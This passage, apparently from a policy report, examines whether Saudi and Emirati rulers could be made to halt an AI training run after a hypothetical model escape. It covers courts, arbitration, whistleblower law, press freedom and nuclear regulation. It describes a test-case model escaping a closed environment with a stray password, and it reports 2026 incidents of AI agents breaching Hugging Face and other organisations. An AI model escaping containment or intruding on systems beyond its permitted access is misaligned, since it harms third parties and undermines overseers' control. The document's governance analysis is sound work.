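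Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only if they give other elites access to the state, because that gives potential challengers some power of their own. Abu Dhabi meets this condition better than Riyadh does today. The president's brothers control large parts of the government and its wealth, and the rulers of the other emirates have their own territory and police. But Sheikh Tahnoon, one of the insiders best placed to restrain the president, chairs the AI company, so if he used his influence over a halt order, he might well use it to block the order.

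### The Ritz-Carlton

The Saudi arrangement ended abruptly on 4 November 2017, when King Salman set up an anti-corruption committee by royal order and put Crown Prince Mohammed in charge of it. The order exempted the committee from existing laws and regulations and allowed it to arrest people, ban them from travelling and freeze their accounts. The arrests began within hours, and the government used the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh as a prison.

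The detainees included Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the country's best-known investor; Bakr bin Laden, chairman of its largest construction group; Waleed al-Ibrahim, who controlled the broadcaster MBC; and several current and former ministers. Prince Miteb bin Abdullah, a son of the previous king, was probably the most important politically. He commanded the National Guard, an armed force that was separate from the army and that his father had led for decades. King Salman dismissed him the day he was detained.

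The royal court announced in January 2019 that the committee had finished its work. It had summoned 381 people, some only as witnesses. According to the royal court, 87 confessed and settled, giving up property, company shares and cash worth more than 400 billion riyals, or about $107 billion. Prosecutors refused to settle with 56 others because of criminal charges against them, and eight more rejected a settlement and faced prosecution. Outsiders can't check the total, because the government published neither the evidence nor the terms. The finance minister said the treasury had collected about 50 billion riyals in 2018. Much of the rest may have been land and shares, and estimates of their value can vary.

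The detainees who settled had no public trial, and no court is known to have reviewed their detention. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that at least 17 detainees had needed hospital treatment after physical abuse and that one had died in custody. The government denied abusing anyone. Ibrahim al-Assaf, a former finance minister whom the committee held and then cleared, returned to cabinet meetings within months and became foreign minister at the end of 2018.

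Defenders of the operation can fairly say that corruption among princes and contractors was widespread, that many Saudis were pleased to see them arrested, and that the ordinary courts had hardly ever touched such people. A state that could lock up Prince Alwaleed can certainly make Humain's engineers switch off the training run in the test case. But Saudi Arabia had laws on arrest and criminal procedure, the king set them aside with one sentence in a royal order, and he could set aside a halt rule in the same way.

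The effect of the arrests on foreign investment is less clear than critics often suggest. Foreign direct investment fell from about $7.5 billion in 2016 to $1.4 billion in 2017, according to United Nations figures, then recovered to between $3 billion and $5 billion in each of the next two years. The arrests came late in 2017, and foreign companies had sold some large Saudi assets that year, so the arrests can't explain much of the fall. Jamal Khashoggi's murder in October 2018 makes the later figures hard to interpret too. Investment has grown since, but in 2024 it was still far below the official target of about $100 billion a year by 2030. The most famous detainee, Prince Alwaleed, was doing business with the state again by 2022, when PIF paid about $1.5 billion for a 17 per cent stake in his company.

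The commitment theories would predict a worse result. One explanation is that foreigners noticed that nearly all the targets were Saudis. Another is oil, which lets the state pay for its own projects when private investors hesitate. The insiders fared worse than the foreigners. In Myerson's model, a leader's supporters restrain him because they can act together against him. After November 2017 Prince Miteb's branch no longer had an army, and every other branch had seen how easily it was lost. Knutsen and Fjelde's favourable finding on monarchies was published four years earlier, so it can't reflect this change.

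### Why autocrats give judges real power

Without strong insiders, a ruler might still bind himself by setting up courts that he agrees to obey. Many authoritarian rulers do give judges real power, and Ginsburg and Moustafa's *The Functions of Courts in Authoritarian Politics* explains why. Independent courts reassure investors and make a government look lawful. They can also settle quarrels inside the regime, as Chile's constitutional tribunal did between the branches of Pinochet's military. And a ruler can learn from lawsuits what his subordinates are doing, which is hard to find out where the press is weak. In the test case, if an engineer could take Humain to court over the escape, the crown prince might hear about it without relying on a chain of nervous managers.

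A ruler gets these benefits only if judges sometimes rule against the government, so he has to keep them away from the things he cares about most. Ginsburg and Moustafa describe how rulers do this by rewarding cautious judges, sending sensitive cases to special courts, limiting who can sue and weakening the lawyers' groups that might support a bold judge. Rulers rarely need to attack judges openly. Egypt's constitutional court overturned dozens of government measures but never ruled on the emergency laws or on the transfer of civilians to military courts. Singapore's judges have a good deal of independence in economic cases but do little to restrain the government politically.

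How far a ruler lets courts protect investors depends on how much he needs their money. In Myerson's *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* (2008), stronger protection for investors raises the ruler's revenue but also his risk of losing power. A ruler with oil has less to gain from offering it. Ginsburg and Moustafa name Saudi Arabia as a state that can do without broad legal protection for investors because its revenue comes from a narrow source. Both governments say they want to end their reliance on oil, partly through AI. That should slowly make good courts more valuable to them, at least in commercial cases. Saudi Arabia passed a commercial courts law in 2020 and its first civil code in 2023, which fits this prediction.

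### The judges in both countries

Both judiciaries are formally independent. Article 94 of the UAE constitution makes judges subject only to the law and their own conscience. The president appoints the judges of the Federal Supreme Court with the approval of the seven rulers, and Article 97 protects them from removal. But the same article allows a judge's term to end when a contract does, and many judges in the UAE are foreigners on contracts. Gabriela Knaul, then the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, visited in 2014 and warned that short renewable contracts left foreign judges open to pressure. Instead of dismissing such a judge, the government can wait a few months and not renew the contract.

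A dispute about G42 would probably not go to the federal courts first, because Abu Dhabi has its own judicial system. The president's brother, Sheikh Mansour, has long chaired the department that runs it. Companies in the emirate's financial free zone use separate common-law courts with experienced foreign judges. These courts handle contract disputes well, but they also exist by decree.

In Saudi Arabia, Article 46 of the Basic Law makes the judiciary independent and places judges under no authority except Islamic law. But under Article 52, the king appoints and removes judges by royal order, on the proposal of the Supreme Judicial Council, whose head he also appoints. In 2022 the authorities arrested a group of judges, and the rights group DAWN later reported that prosecutors had charged ten of them with high treason. The arrests probably made other judges doubt that Article 46 would protect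 them.

### Could anyone sue over a halt order?

Saudi law offers a starting point for forcing a halt. The Board of Grievances, the kingdom's administrative court system, can cancel unlawful government decisions, and under its law an agency's refusal to make a decision that the rules require also counts as a decision. If SDAIA's draft policy became binding and required the agency to stop a run after an escape, somebody could in principle challenge its failure to do so.

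In the test case, it is hard to say who could bring a case. The engineer has lost no right of her own, people abroad who might be in danger do not know about the incident, and a rival company would have trouble explaining how it found out. The Board is also barred from hearing cases about "acts of sovereignty", and the UAE's courts have a similar exclusion. Neither country has a precise public definition of the term, so a government lawyer could at least try to argue that it covers a decision about the national AI champion.

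Article 99 of the UAE constitution lets the Federal Supreme Court hear disputes between emirates, so Dubai could in theory sue Abu Dhabi over a dangerous data centre near their border. But the rulers nearly always settle such disputes privately, and one would go to court only after a very serious incident.

Getting a court to block a halt ordered by the ruler would be at least as difficult, and here weak courts help safety. G42 is not going to sue the ruler, who is the brother of its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. Microsoft, as a minority shareholder, might have a claim, but a judge on a renewable contract is unlikely to order the machines turned back on against the ruler's wishes. An American company would immediately ask for an injunction against a halt ordered by its own government, and might get one. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's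 steel mills, although he said that the Korean War required it, and he returned them at once.

No comparable judgment against a ruler is publicly known in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Many judgments go unpublished, so rulers may have lost smaller cases, but a serious defeat would be hard to hide. Kuwait came closer in 2012, when its Constitutional Court ruled the emir's decree dissolving parliament invalid and annulled the election that followed. The opposition had won that election, so the ruling helped the government.

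American courts would be more useful for blocking a halt than for starting one. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, they have presumed that they can't review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law. An engineer in California who asked a judge to make a reluctant regulator act would probably lose too, but she could turn elsewhere, including to the state's attorney general and the newspapers.

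### Arbitration as a substitute

Foreign investors in the Gulf have long relied on arbitrators whom the ruler can't dismiss. Their contracts often provide for private arbitration in London, Paris or Singapore, and investment treaties let them bring claims against the state itself. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both joined the New York Convention, under which courts in more than 160 other states will enforce an arbitrator's award. A winner can therefore pursue the loser's commercial assets abroad, and both states own many such assets.

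Arbitrators have overruled a Saudi king on something he cared about. In 1954 the government gave the shipowner Aristotle Onassis priority in carrying Saudi oil. Aramco, then an American company, objected that its 1933 concession let it choose its own ships, and in 1958 an arbitration tribunal decided in its favour. The government complied, but in 1963 it barred its agencies from agreeing to arbitration without permission. Saudi law still requires them in most cases to get approval from the prime minister, who is now the crown prince. When the kingdom joined the World Bank's arbitration centre in 1980, it reserved the right not to submit disputes about oil or acts of sovereignty.

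So arbitration can bind these rulers in a way that their own courts can't. The difficulty for AI safety is that it protects companies and investors. Aramco went to arbitration to keep its oil moving on its own terms, and an investor in a data centre will usually want the machines to keep running. A French developer such as Mistral could invoke the investment treaty that France and Saudi Arabia signed in 2002. The United States has had no such treaty with either country, so American companies depend on their contracts. People living near the data centre, or in any country that an escaped model might damage, have no claim under these arrangements.

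Arbitrators rarely order a state to reverse a halt, but they can make it expensive. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations early. The Swedish company Vattenfall brought a claim at the World Bank's arbitration centre, and in 2021 Germany agreed to pay it about €1.4 billion as part of a wider settlement with the industry. But in 2016 a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over health warnings on cigarette packets, accepting that a government may regulate in good faith to protect the public. Under that reasoning, a halt backed by published reasons and an inspector's report would have a good chance, and would be much easier to defend than one ordered by telephone from the palace with no record of why.

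In the test case, the ruler stopped the run if the chance of discovery was above 10 per cent. If he also expects a one in five chance that stopping will mean paying partners $1 billion, it costs him another $200 million on average, and he stops only if the chance of discovery is above 30 per cent.

The parties could instead write contracts that favor safety. G42 or Humain could agree with its foreign partners that it may always halt for safety without breaching the contract, but that resuming after an escape without an inspector's signature is a breach. The state could then deposit, say, $500 million with a bank abroad, enough to match the whole cost of the delay, and let arbitrators award it to the partners if the company resumed without permission. The partners would gain from reporting a violation, though they would still need to know that the model had escaped. The ruler could not cancel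 the deposit by decree, and the arbitrators would have to decide only whether an inspector had signed.

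## Whether a concealed danger would come to light

The foreign partners could claim that deposit only if they learned the model had escaped. In the test case, perhaps 20 people know: the engineers on shift, a few colleagues and the managers above them. They all work for the company, and most of the people they would normally report to have a reason to keep the escape quiet.

### Patrols and alarms

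An overseer can search for problems or wait for somebody to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called these methods police patrols and fire alarms. They were answering critics who thought the US Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies. They argued that Congress did few patrols because relying on complaints took less effort, and it had created procedures that let companies, citizens and pressure groups complain when an agency ignored the law. An agency that expects complaints may also behave better.

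According to Brookings' *A Congressional Oversight Office*, polarisation has largely stopped Congress from carrying out routine inspections, so the United States now depends heavily on people who report problems.

Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, explain when complaints fail to alert an overseer to a problem. Complaints can be biased, because people complain when an official wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when he wrongly grants one. Similarly, Humain's customers would complain at once if its service went down, but might not mind if it ran a dangerous model that did their work well. Overseers also stop listening to someone who complains about everything, so they could easily ignore a rival AI company or a campaigner who opposes all data centres.

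The other problem is that a concealed danger would be hard to prove. In Cameron and Gordon's analysis, voters can learn a lot from an election challenger's accusations, but only if checking them takes almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls the accusations fake and many voters ignore them. An engineer who says that a model escaped has the same difficulty. The training logs would prove it, but they belong to the company, and she may break the law by copying them.

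A ruler can create patrols by decree, since they need only staff and access. Alarms depend on people who are willing to take a risk, and a small change in their willingness makes a large difference. Suppose that each of the 20 people has a 2 per cent chance of telling somebody outside. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

That is well above the 10 per cent at which the ruler preferred to halt in the earlier calculation. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.2 per cent, the result is

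1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.04,

and he lets the run continue. The numbers are invented, and the 20 people would not decide independently, since one colleague's arrest would frighten all the others.

Fear affects random inspections much less. An inspector who examines a random fifth of the company's logged incidents has a 20 per cent chance of finding the escape even if nobody dares to speak to him, provided that nobody has edited the log. But a Saudi or Emirati inspector would report to his own government, so he would help if managers were hiding the escape from the ruler, but would help little if the ruler were hiding it from the world.

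### Why oil makes a free press less useful to a ruler

Managers who hide bad news from the ruler also create a problem for him, and a free press could help him find out. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) uses this idea to explain why some dictators tolerate critical newspapers. A dictator can't watch all his officials, but he can punish the lazy and corrupt ones that reporters expose. The others then work harder, and the government runs better. But the public reads the same newspapers and may decide to get rid of him.

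A simplified version of the argument shows where oil comes in. Let A be the ruler's income from oil. The rest of the economy brings him 60 if a free press keeps his officials honest and 50 if it doesn't. He has a 90 per cent chance of staying in power with a free press and a 97 per cent chance without one. He prefers a free press if

0.90 × (A + 60) > 0.97 × (A + 50).

Without oil, a free press is worth 54 to the ruler and censorship 48.5, so he allows a free press. If oil brings in 200, a free press is worth 234 and censorship 242.5, so he censors. With these numbers, he switches to censorship when oil income reaches about 79. Oil makes censorship more attractive because it gives him more to lose and keeps coming in even if his officials are mediocre.

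Egorov and colleagues tested the theory on data from many countries over several years. They controlled for lasting differences between countries, such as history and culture, and for other factors including wealth, democracy, population and the size of government. The media were less free in oil-rich economies, and the effect was especially strong in countries that were not democracies.

More recent rankings roughly fit this pattern. Norway, a democracy with plenty of oil, has come first in the press freedom index of Reporters Without Borders (RSF, 2026) for ten years running. But Qatar, a Gulf monarchy very rich in gas, ranks 75th of 180, far above its neighbours. Oil and gas seem to make censorship more likely, but rulers can still choose how much to censor.

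As the two states earn more from AI, their rulers will probably value honest information more. An oilfield will keep producing if its managers exaggerate a little, but a model may not work at all if its developers lie about its test results. A ruler could get honest information without a free press, though, by circulating confidential news reports, as China's leaders did, or by setting up an anonymous line from the engineers to his own office. Either would alert him to a danger without revealing it to anyone abroad.

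### The press and the laws on rumours

Freedom House, a research organisation in Washington, rates political rights and civil liberties in every country. Its *Saudi Arabia* gives the kingdom 9 points out of 100 for 2025, and its *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the UAE 18. Both countries score zero out of four for free media, government openness and the freedom of non-governmental organisations.

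Freedom House rates the two countries a little higher on internet freedom. In the 2025 edition, Saudi Arabia scored 25 out of 100, the UAE 28 and the United States 73. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both got zero on self-censorship, the worst possible score. These may be the latest ratings for the two countries, because Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries in 2026 (Vesteinsson 2026, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*).

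In Reporters Without Borders' 2026 press freedom index, the UAE rose six places to 158th and Saudi Arabia fell 14 to 176th, one place above Iran, according to The New Arab's *Post-Assad Syria sees improvement in press freedoms amid worldwide decline* (2026). The United States fell seven places. All these scores rely on experts' judgement and mostly concern political reporting. They can't show how a Gulf newspaper would treat a software accident, although both countries' laws give editors good reasons not to report one.

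The UAE's main law on online speech is a 2021 decree-law "on combatting rumours and cybercrimes". Anyone who spreads false news online faces at least a year in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000). The minimums double if the post stirs up public opinion against the authorities or appears during a crisis. The offence also covers reports that contradict official announcements. If a government office had blamed the overnight shutdown on a software fault, an engineer who posted the truth could be prosecuted just for contradicting it. Separate provisions punish people who harm the state's reputation or reveal confidential information from their work.

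Saudi law gives prosecutors even more discretion. Under the 2007 cybercrime law, a person can go to prison for up to five years for online material that harms "public order". A 2011 law on classified information allows up to 20 years for disclosing state secrets. It isn't obvious whether Humain's training logs would count as secret, and that uncertainty would probably discourage an engineer from disclosing them.

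The local press has little independence from the people it would have to expose. In 2025 the UAE merged its media regulator with WAM, the state news agency, to create the National Media Authority, according to State Media Monitor (2026). WAM, which reports on Sheikh Tahnoon's board meetings, is now part of the body that regulates other journalists. The English-language newspaper The National belongs to the media group IMI, which Sheikh Mansour controls. WAM and The National publish useful facts about Abu Dhabi's AI companies, often before anyone else does, but usually the companies are happy to have those facts published.

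People inside the two countries have also lost access to some outside sources. According to CIVICUS Monitor (2026), 12 human rights organisations protested in May 2026 that Meta had blocked users there from seeing the Facebook and Instagram accounts of independent groups and researchers. They said the governments had reportedly asked for this. An engineer in Riyadh might therefore never see the page of a group that could advise her.

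### What happened to people who raised alarms

One Emirati's warning about dangerous software was very effective. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, an engineer and human rights defender, received text messages with links promising secrets about torture in the country's prisons. Instead of opening the links, he sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Its researchers and the security firm Lookout traced the links to the Pegasus spyware and found previously unknown flaws in the iPhone's software. About ten days later, Apple released a fix for iPhone owners worldwide.

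Mansoor had what Cameron and Gordon look for: a reason to complain, hard evidence, and independent experts who could check it. But the experts were all abroad, and no Emirati institution helped him.

Security officers arrested Mansoor in March 2017. In 2018 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison over his online posts, on charges that included damaging the country's reputation. In December 2023 the authorities put him on trial again with more than 80 other people, whom they accused of supporting a terrorist organisation. In July 2024 the court sentenced 43 defendants to life and ten others to shorter terms, including 15 years for Mansoor. The Supreme Court upheld his sentence and those of four other human rights defenders in March 2025. Freedom House found that the second trial lacked due process and cut the UAE's score on punishment for online speech from two points to zero.

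The charges that sent him to prison concerned his posts and his political activity, not the text messages. But any Emirati engineer who discovers a danger and thinks of sending evidence to foreign researchers will know that the last person to do so later went to prison.

Saudi courts have punished people for much less than revealing a concealed danger. Freedom House lists a British man sentenced to ten years for a post he had deleted, and a cartoonist for a Qatari newspaper sentenced to 23 years after a secret trial. In June 2025 the kingdom executed Turki al-Jasser, a journalist who had written online about women's rights and other sensitive subjects, after convicting him of terrorism and treason. CBS News reported that Reporters Without Borders cited a journalist's 2025 execution when it published its latest press freedom index.

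Some evidence is more encouraging. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Saudi authorities released dozens of people they had imprisoned for online posts or activism, although some then faced travel bans. There is no public record of either country imprisoning an AI engineer for reporting a safety problem. A Saudi or Emirati official could fairly argue that technical warnings are quite different from political criticism, and that the government wants to hear such warnings.

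But engineers can't be sure where the boundary is, and it may move. Anyone who warns about Humain's model is also claiming that the crown prince's company has lost control of something. Even when Saudi Arabia hosted the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations conference, in December 2024, the authorities pressed the organisers to take down a video in which a Saudi activist criticised the country's human rights record, according to Freedom House.

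### Would the engineer have legal protection?

Saudi Arabia has a whistleblower law, issued by royal decree in February 2024. It protects whistleblowers, witnesses, experts and victims, and sets up a protection programme under the Public Prosecution. The programme can conceal their identities, move them somewhere safer and protect them from retaliation at work. This could be valuable to an accountant who discovers that a manager is taking bribes.

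The law protects people who report crimes, but as with the UAE's criminal law, it is hard to identify a crime in the test case, because nobody told the model to use the password. SDAIA's risk framework is voluntary, so ignoring it is not an offence either. The engineer might get protection if the model had entered another organisation's machines and she reported that as hacking. She probably would not if she reported only that the model was dangerous and that her managers planned to restart it. The law is also meant for reports to the authorities, so it would hardly help her if she called a journalist or a foreign laboratory.

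The UAE has no general whistleblower law. A 2020 federal law protects witnesses and people in a similar position, but only in criminal cases. Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial free zone, adopted whistleblower rules in 2024 that forbid retaliation and require companies to set up reporting channels. If the company were registered there, its staff could use those channels, but the rules mainly cover financial crime and breaches of the zone's own regulations. The zone seems to have no regulation on what an AI company must do when a model escapes.

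She could still report the problem inside the company, and the law doesn't stop a good manager from welcoming the report. The difficulty comes if the manager tells her to forget about it.

Engineers elsewhere have somewhat better protection, though not in every case. California's frontier AI law protects employees whose job includes managing serious safety risks, if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An ordinary engineer in the test case might not be covered, because her job might not include managing those risks and a stray password might not suggest a catastrophe. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, so it too depends on finding a rule that the company has broken. The main difference is that an engineer in California can talk to a newspaper if the law doesn't protect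 her, and the worst she would probably face is losing her job.

Most engineers in the Gulf's AI industry are foreigners whose right to live there usually depends on their work. In the UAE, an employer normally sponsors the visa, and a dismissed engineer has a few months at most to find another sponsor or leave. Some of the best-paid specialists hold ten-year "golden visas" that don't depend on an employer, which should make them more willing to report a danger. Saudi Arabia replaced employer sponsorship with contract-based employment in 2025, according to Freedom House. That reform gives Humain less power over its foreign staff, but the government owns Humain and still decides who may stay in the country.

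The UAE showed in 2024 how quickly it can act against foreigners. In July, after a summary trial, a court gave 57 Bangladeshis long prison sentences for offences related to their protests in the UAE against the government of Bangladesh. The president pardoned all of them in September, and the authorities began deporting them.

Foreigners can go home, which is one advantage they have over citizens. An American engineer who has left G42 can speak to a reporter in San Francisco without much fear of an Emirati prison, unless she wants to work in the Gulf again. An Emirati colleague would have to leave her relatives behind to speak as safely.

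### Secrets that came out anyway

That is roughly how the world learned about Project Raven, the Emirati hacking operation. Lori Stroud, a former analyst at the US National Security Agency, worked on it in Abu Dhabi from 2014. She left after discovering that it was spying on Americans, and later told Reuters, which published the story in January 2019, more than a year after she had left. With a similar delay, the company in the test case would have finished training the model long before the public found out.

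Leaks also come out of Saudi state companies. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal described an internal audit at Neom, a huge construction project whose board the crown prince chairs. The auditors found evidence that some managers had deliberately manipulated its finances. Somebody with access to very sensitive papers was therefore willing to share them. The findings also suggest that managers on one of the crown prince's favourite projects had been hiding bad news from the board. Reuters' September report on the redesigned AI campus in Abu Dhabi also relied on unnamed sources.

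So people sometimes reveal even secrets that the two governments guard closely. But these secrets had lasted for months or years, and dozens or hundreds of people knew them. An overnight escape would be easier to keep quiet if only 20 people knew about it and their managers described it as a software fault.

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres at the beginning of March 2026 are a different kind of evidence, because Amazon published the news itself. It first wrote on its public status page for outages that objects had struck one of its data centres in the UAE and started a fire. It soon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the country, and that a strike close to another site, in Bahrain, had caused damage. News organisations around the world got the story from Amazon.

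The Emirati authorities were trying to control information about the war at the time. They warned residents not to film or share pictures of attacks, and arrested dozens of people over videos, some of which they called fake or misleading. The defence ministry published regular totals of the missiles and drones Iran had fired, but the useful details about the data centres came from a company in Seattle.

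Amazon's disclosure gives some reason to hope that American operators will report bad news from the UAE, but Amazon could hardly have kept quiet, since its customers' systems had stopped working and they wanted to know why. It also had no reason to be embarrassed, because Iran was to blame. If a model escaped during training, no customer would lose service, and the company would have to admit its own mistake to report the escape.

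### How the AI incidents of 2026 became public

Several AI companies have had to make that kind of admission this year, so we can check who raises the alarm when a model does something its developer did not intend.

The best-documented case is an attack between 11 and 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably been responsible, and moved to contain them. OpenAI published the report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, published their own reports the same day. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported.

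The victim therefore raised the alarm four days before OpenAI identified its own system as the likely cause. OpenAI is one of the richest AI companies in the world and has a large safety staff, and there is no obvious reason to expect G42 or Humain to do better.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The company deserves credit for revealing this before anyone else did, but some of the tests dated back to April, so even a company that discloses its own incidents can take months to do so. The disclosure also came two weeks after Hugging Face's, when the subject was already in the news. Anthropic might have published anyway, but it probably helped that it would not be the first company to admit such a thing.

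Google confirmed one of its own incidents only after a press report. An incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, came up at a parliamentary hearing. The table shows what each actor did and whether a similar actor could do the same if a state company were training the model in the Gulf.

| Incident | Actor | What the actor did | Possible in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh? |
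|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim | Spoke first | Yes, if the victim is abroad. A local victim would risk contradicting the government |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research | Examined the incident independently | Only if the company invites them |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A US senator | Demanded answers | He could question American partners, but not G42 or Humain |
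| Anthropic's three breaches | Anthropic, the developer | Spoke first and confirmed the facts | Yes, but the law does not clearly require it |
| Google | Journalists | Reported it before Google confirmed it | Mostly from abroad, with a leak |
| Australian Medicare portal | Parliament | Raised it at a hearing | Local councils could ask only with the government's consent |

The councils in the last row can't ask questions freely. The UAE's Federal National Council may discuss matters of public interest, but Article 92 of the constitution lets the cabinet keep a subject off the agenda if it thinks a discussion would harm the country's highest interests. In Saudi Arabia, if the Shura Council wants to question an official, its speaker has to send a request to the prime minister, Crown Prince Mohammed. He also chairs Humain, so the council would need his permission to ask about an escape there.

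Employees can expose a danger by testifying in public as well as by talking to journalists. The witnesses at a New York City Council hearing on AI risks in October included people who had recently left the leading companies, according to the broadcaster KSAT. They could testify under their own names without being detained. It is hard to imagine former Humain staff doing the same at a hearing in Riyadh.

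### Sites that Americans run and sites that the state runs

This record gives defenders of the Gulf states a good deal of support. Companies and a victim made some of the most important disclosures, and no parliament or local newspaper forced them to. The independent experts who examined the Hugging Face attack were private organisations, which can work in any country that lets them in. If an OpenAI model misbehaved at Stargate UAE, OpenAI's staff in San Francisco would probably see the same records as if it had happened in Texas. They would also face the same American journalists, senators and prosecutors. So moving the machines to Abu Dhabi might not make such an incident much easier to hide.

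Critics can point out from the same record that Google confirmed its incident after the press had reported it, and that the companies that volunteered information knew journalists, legislators or their own employees might reveal it first. A company gains more from disclosing a problem when it expects somebody else to reveal it. At a site run by G42 or Humain, most of the local people who could reveal a problem are afraid to, so the company gains less by disclosing it. This is the main reason to expect the two companies to disclose less than OpenAI or Anthropic, even if their managers are just as honest.

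Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different sites. If an American company operates the site, people in a fairly free country can still report a danger from a distance. Mixed arrangements are harder to judge. If an American developer rents machines from Humain but employs its own engineers, those engineers can report a danger at home. If Humain's engineers train Humain's model on Humain's machines, hardly anyone involved would be safe from the Saudi government if they reported a danger. The government can arrange honest inspections for its own benefit, but foreigners would need their own inspection rights to learn the results.

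In the test case, whether the danger came to light would depend largely on whose machines the model reached after it left the closed environment. If they belonged to a German company, its security staff might notice the intrusion and publish what they found, as Hugging Face did, and then the ruler could not keep the secret for long. If they belonged to the state's own AI company, no outside victim would complain, and other countries would learn of the danger only if one of the 20 people left the country and decided to talk.

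## What nuclear safety and money-laundering controls in the Gulf show

A state company would find it much harder to keep such a secret in the UAE's nuclear power industry. A state company owns the Barakah nuclear power plant, on the coast 280 km west of Abu Dhabi city, but a federal regulator can shut down its four reactors, and foreign inspectors check its nuclear fuel. Barakah is therefore a good starting point for the argument that a monarchy can police its own flagship project.

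### A regulator with a published law

In September 2009 Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed, then president, issued the decree-law that created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR). UAE Legislation's *Federal Decretal Law No. (6) of 2009* (2009) is public and settles most of the points that are still unclear for the AI and Data Authority. Only FANR can license a nuclear plant, and it can suspend or cancel the licence if it sees a danger to nuclear safety. Its inspectors may arrive unannounced, and its rules also cover companies registered in free zones. Anyone who conceals documents from FANR, or breaks its rules through negligence, risks up to a year in prison and a fine of up to 50 million dirhams (about $13.6 million).

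Emirati officials have already written much of the rule that the engineers in the test case need, though they wrote it for reactors. Its definition of an accident would be especially useful. It includes imminent accidents and "unauthorized actions whether harmful or non-harmful", as long as the possible consequences for safety are too serious to ignore. A model that used a stray password and did no damage would probably meet a similar definition, and the company would then have to notify the regulator.

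The law also bars members of FANR's board, whom the cabinet appoints for three-year terms, from taking part, even indirectly, in any activity that FANR regulates. The same rule would keep Peng Xiao off a body that regulated G42. The board chooses the director general, and it first appointed William Travers, an American who had run operations at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and then advised the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as MEED's *OLD Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed issues nuclear decree* (2009) reported. Another foreign specialist, Christer Viktorsson, later took over and still had the job in April 2026, according to OGN News.

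Foreign chiefs probably helped. A nuclear expert who approves an unsafe reactor will lose the respect of colleagues worldwide, and he can resign and go home if someone pressures him. But like the foreign judges, he may want his contract renewed. By August 2025, more than 78 per cent of the rest of the staff were Emirati, according to Gulf Today (2025).

FANR gets its money from the government, its own fees and any donations its board accepts. The board approves the budget, and an outside auditor checks the accounts. The plant's owner, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), is separate from FANR. According to a leaked American embassy cable, WikiLeaks' *cable 09ABUDHABI953* (2009), the government planned ENEC as an Abu Dhabi entity when it created the federal regulator. ENEC set up an operating company, Nawah, and sold 18 per cent of it to the Korean utility KEPCO.

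This separation has limits. Sheikh Khalifa was ruler of Abu Dhabi as well as president, so he had authority over both the regulator and the owner. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, now secretary-general of Abu Dhabi's AI council, chaired ENEC for much of the construction period. The cabinet can replace a FANR board member for "any action that conflicts with the Authority's interests or objectives", which could cover almost anything. An engineer at Barakah who went to a journalist might be no safer than one at G42, because disclosing information about a nuclear facility without permission is a crime.

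FANR also still lacks the ordinary power to impose administrative fines. The 2009 law allows them, but only under rules that the cabinet has to approve. A review team from the IAEA (2015) urged the government to finish those rules to strengthen FANR's powers. In June 2026 FANR was still developing its regulation on fines and other penalties, according to Gulf Today (2026). The wait has lasted almost 17 years, much longer than the wait for the data law's missing regulations. It has mattered less because FANR could refuse Nawah the licence it needed to start the reactor.

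### The reactor that waited for its operators

In 2009 the government expected the first reactor to come online by 2017 (Gulf News' *UAE to set up region's first nuclear reactor by 2017*). Construction began in July 2012, and ENEC applied for an operating licence in March 2015. Then the date slipped several times:

- In May 2017 ENEC moved the start to 2018. It wanted more time for international assessments and "a reinforcement of operational proficiency for plant personnel", according to Arab News' *UAE delays launch of first nuclear reactor until 2018*.
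- In March 2018 builders finished the reactor. Reuters reported the same month that training delays had pushed the start to 2019, as Dawn (2018) later recalled.
- In May 2018 Nawah completed a review of its own readiness and put fuel loading between the end of 2019 and early 2020.
- On 17 February 2020 FANR issued the operating licence, and the reactor started up that August, about three years late.

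FANR had by then reviewed a 14,000-page application, carried out more than 185 inspections and asked for about 2,000 further pieces of information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*.

The public documents mostly suggest that the reactor was delayed because the operator wasn't ready, not because FANR held it back. Nawah, the operator, announced the 2018 delay itself and said it needed time to prepare its staff and obtain approvals (World Nuclear News, *Barakah 1 start-up schedule revised for operator training*). A month later, an IAEA team found that Nawah still had to finish its operating procedures and train and certify key staff (IAEA, *Report of the INIR Phase 3 Mission to the UAE*, 2018). Problems in South Korea may also have contributed. Emirati operators had expected to gain experience at the Korean reactor on which Barakah's design is based, but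 that reactor started late, partly because investigators found forged test certificates for its cables.

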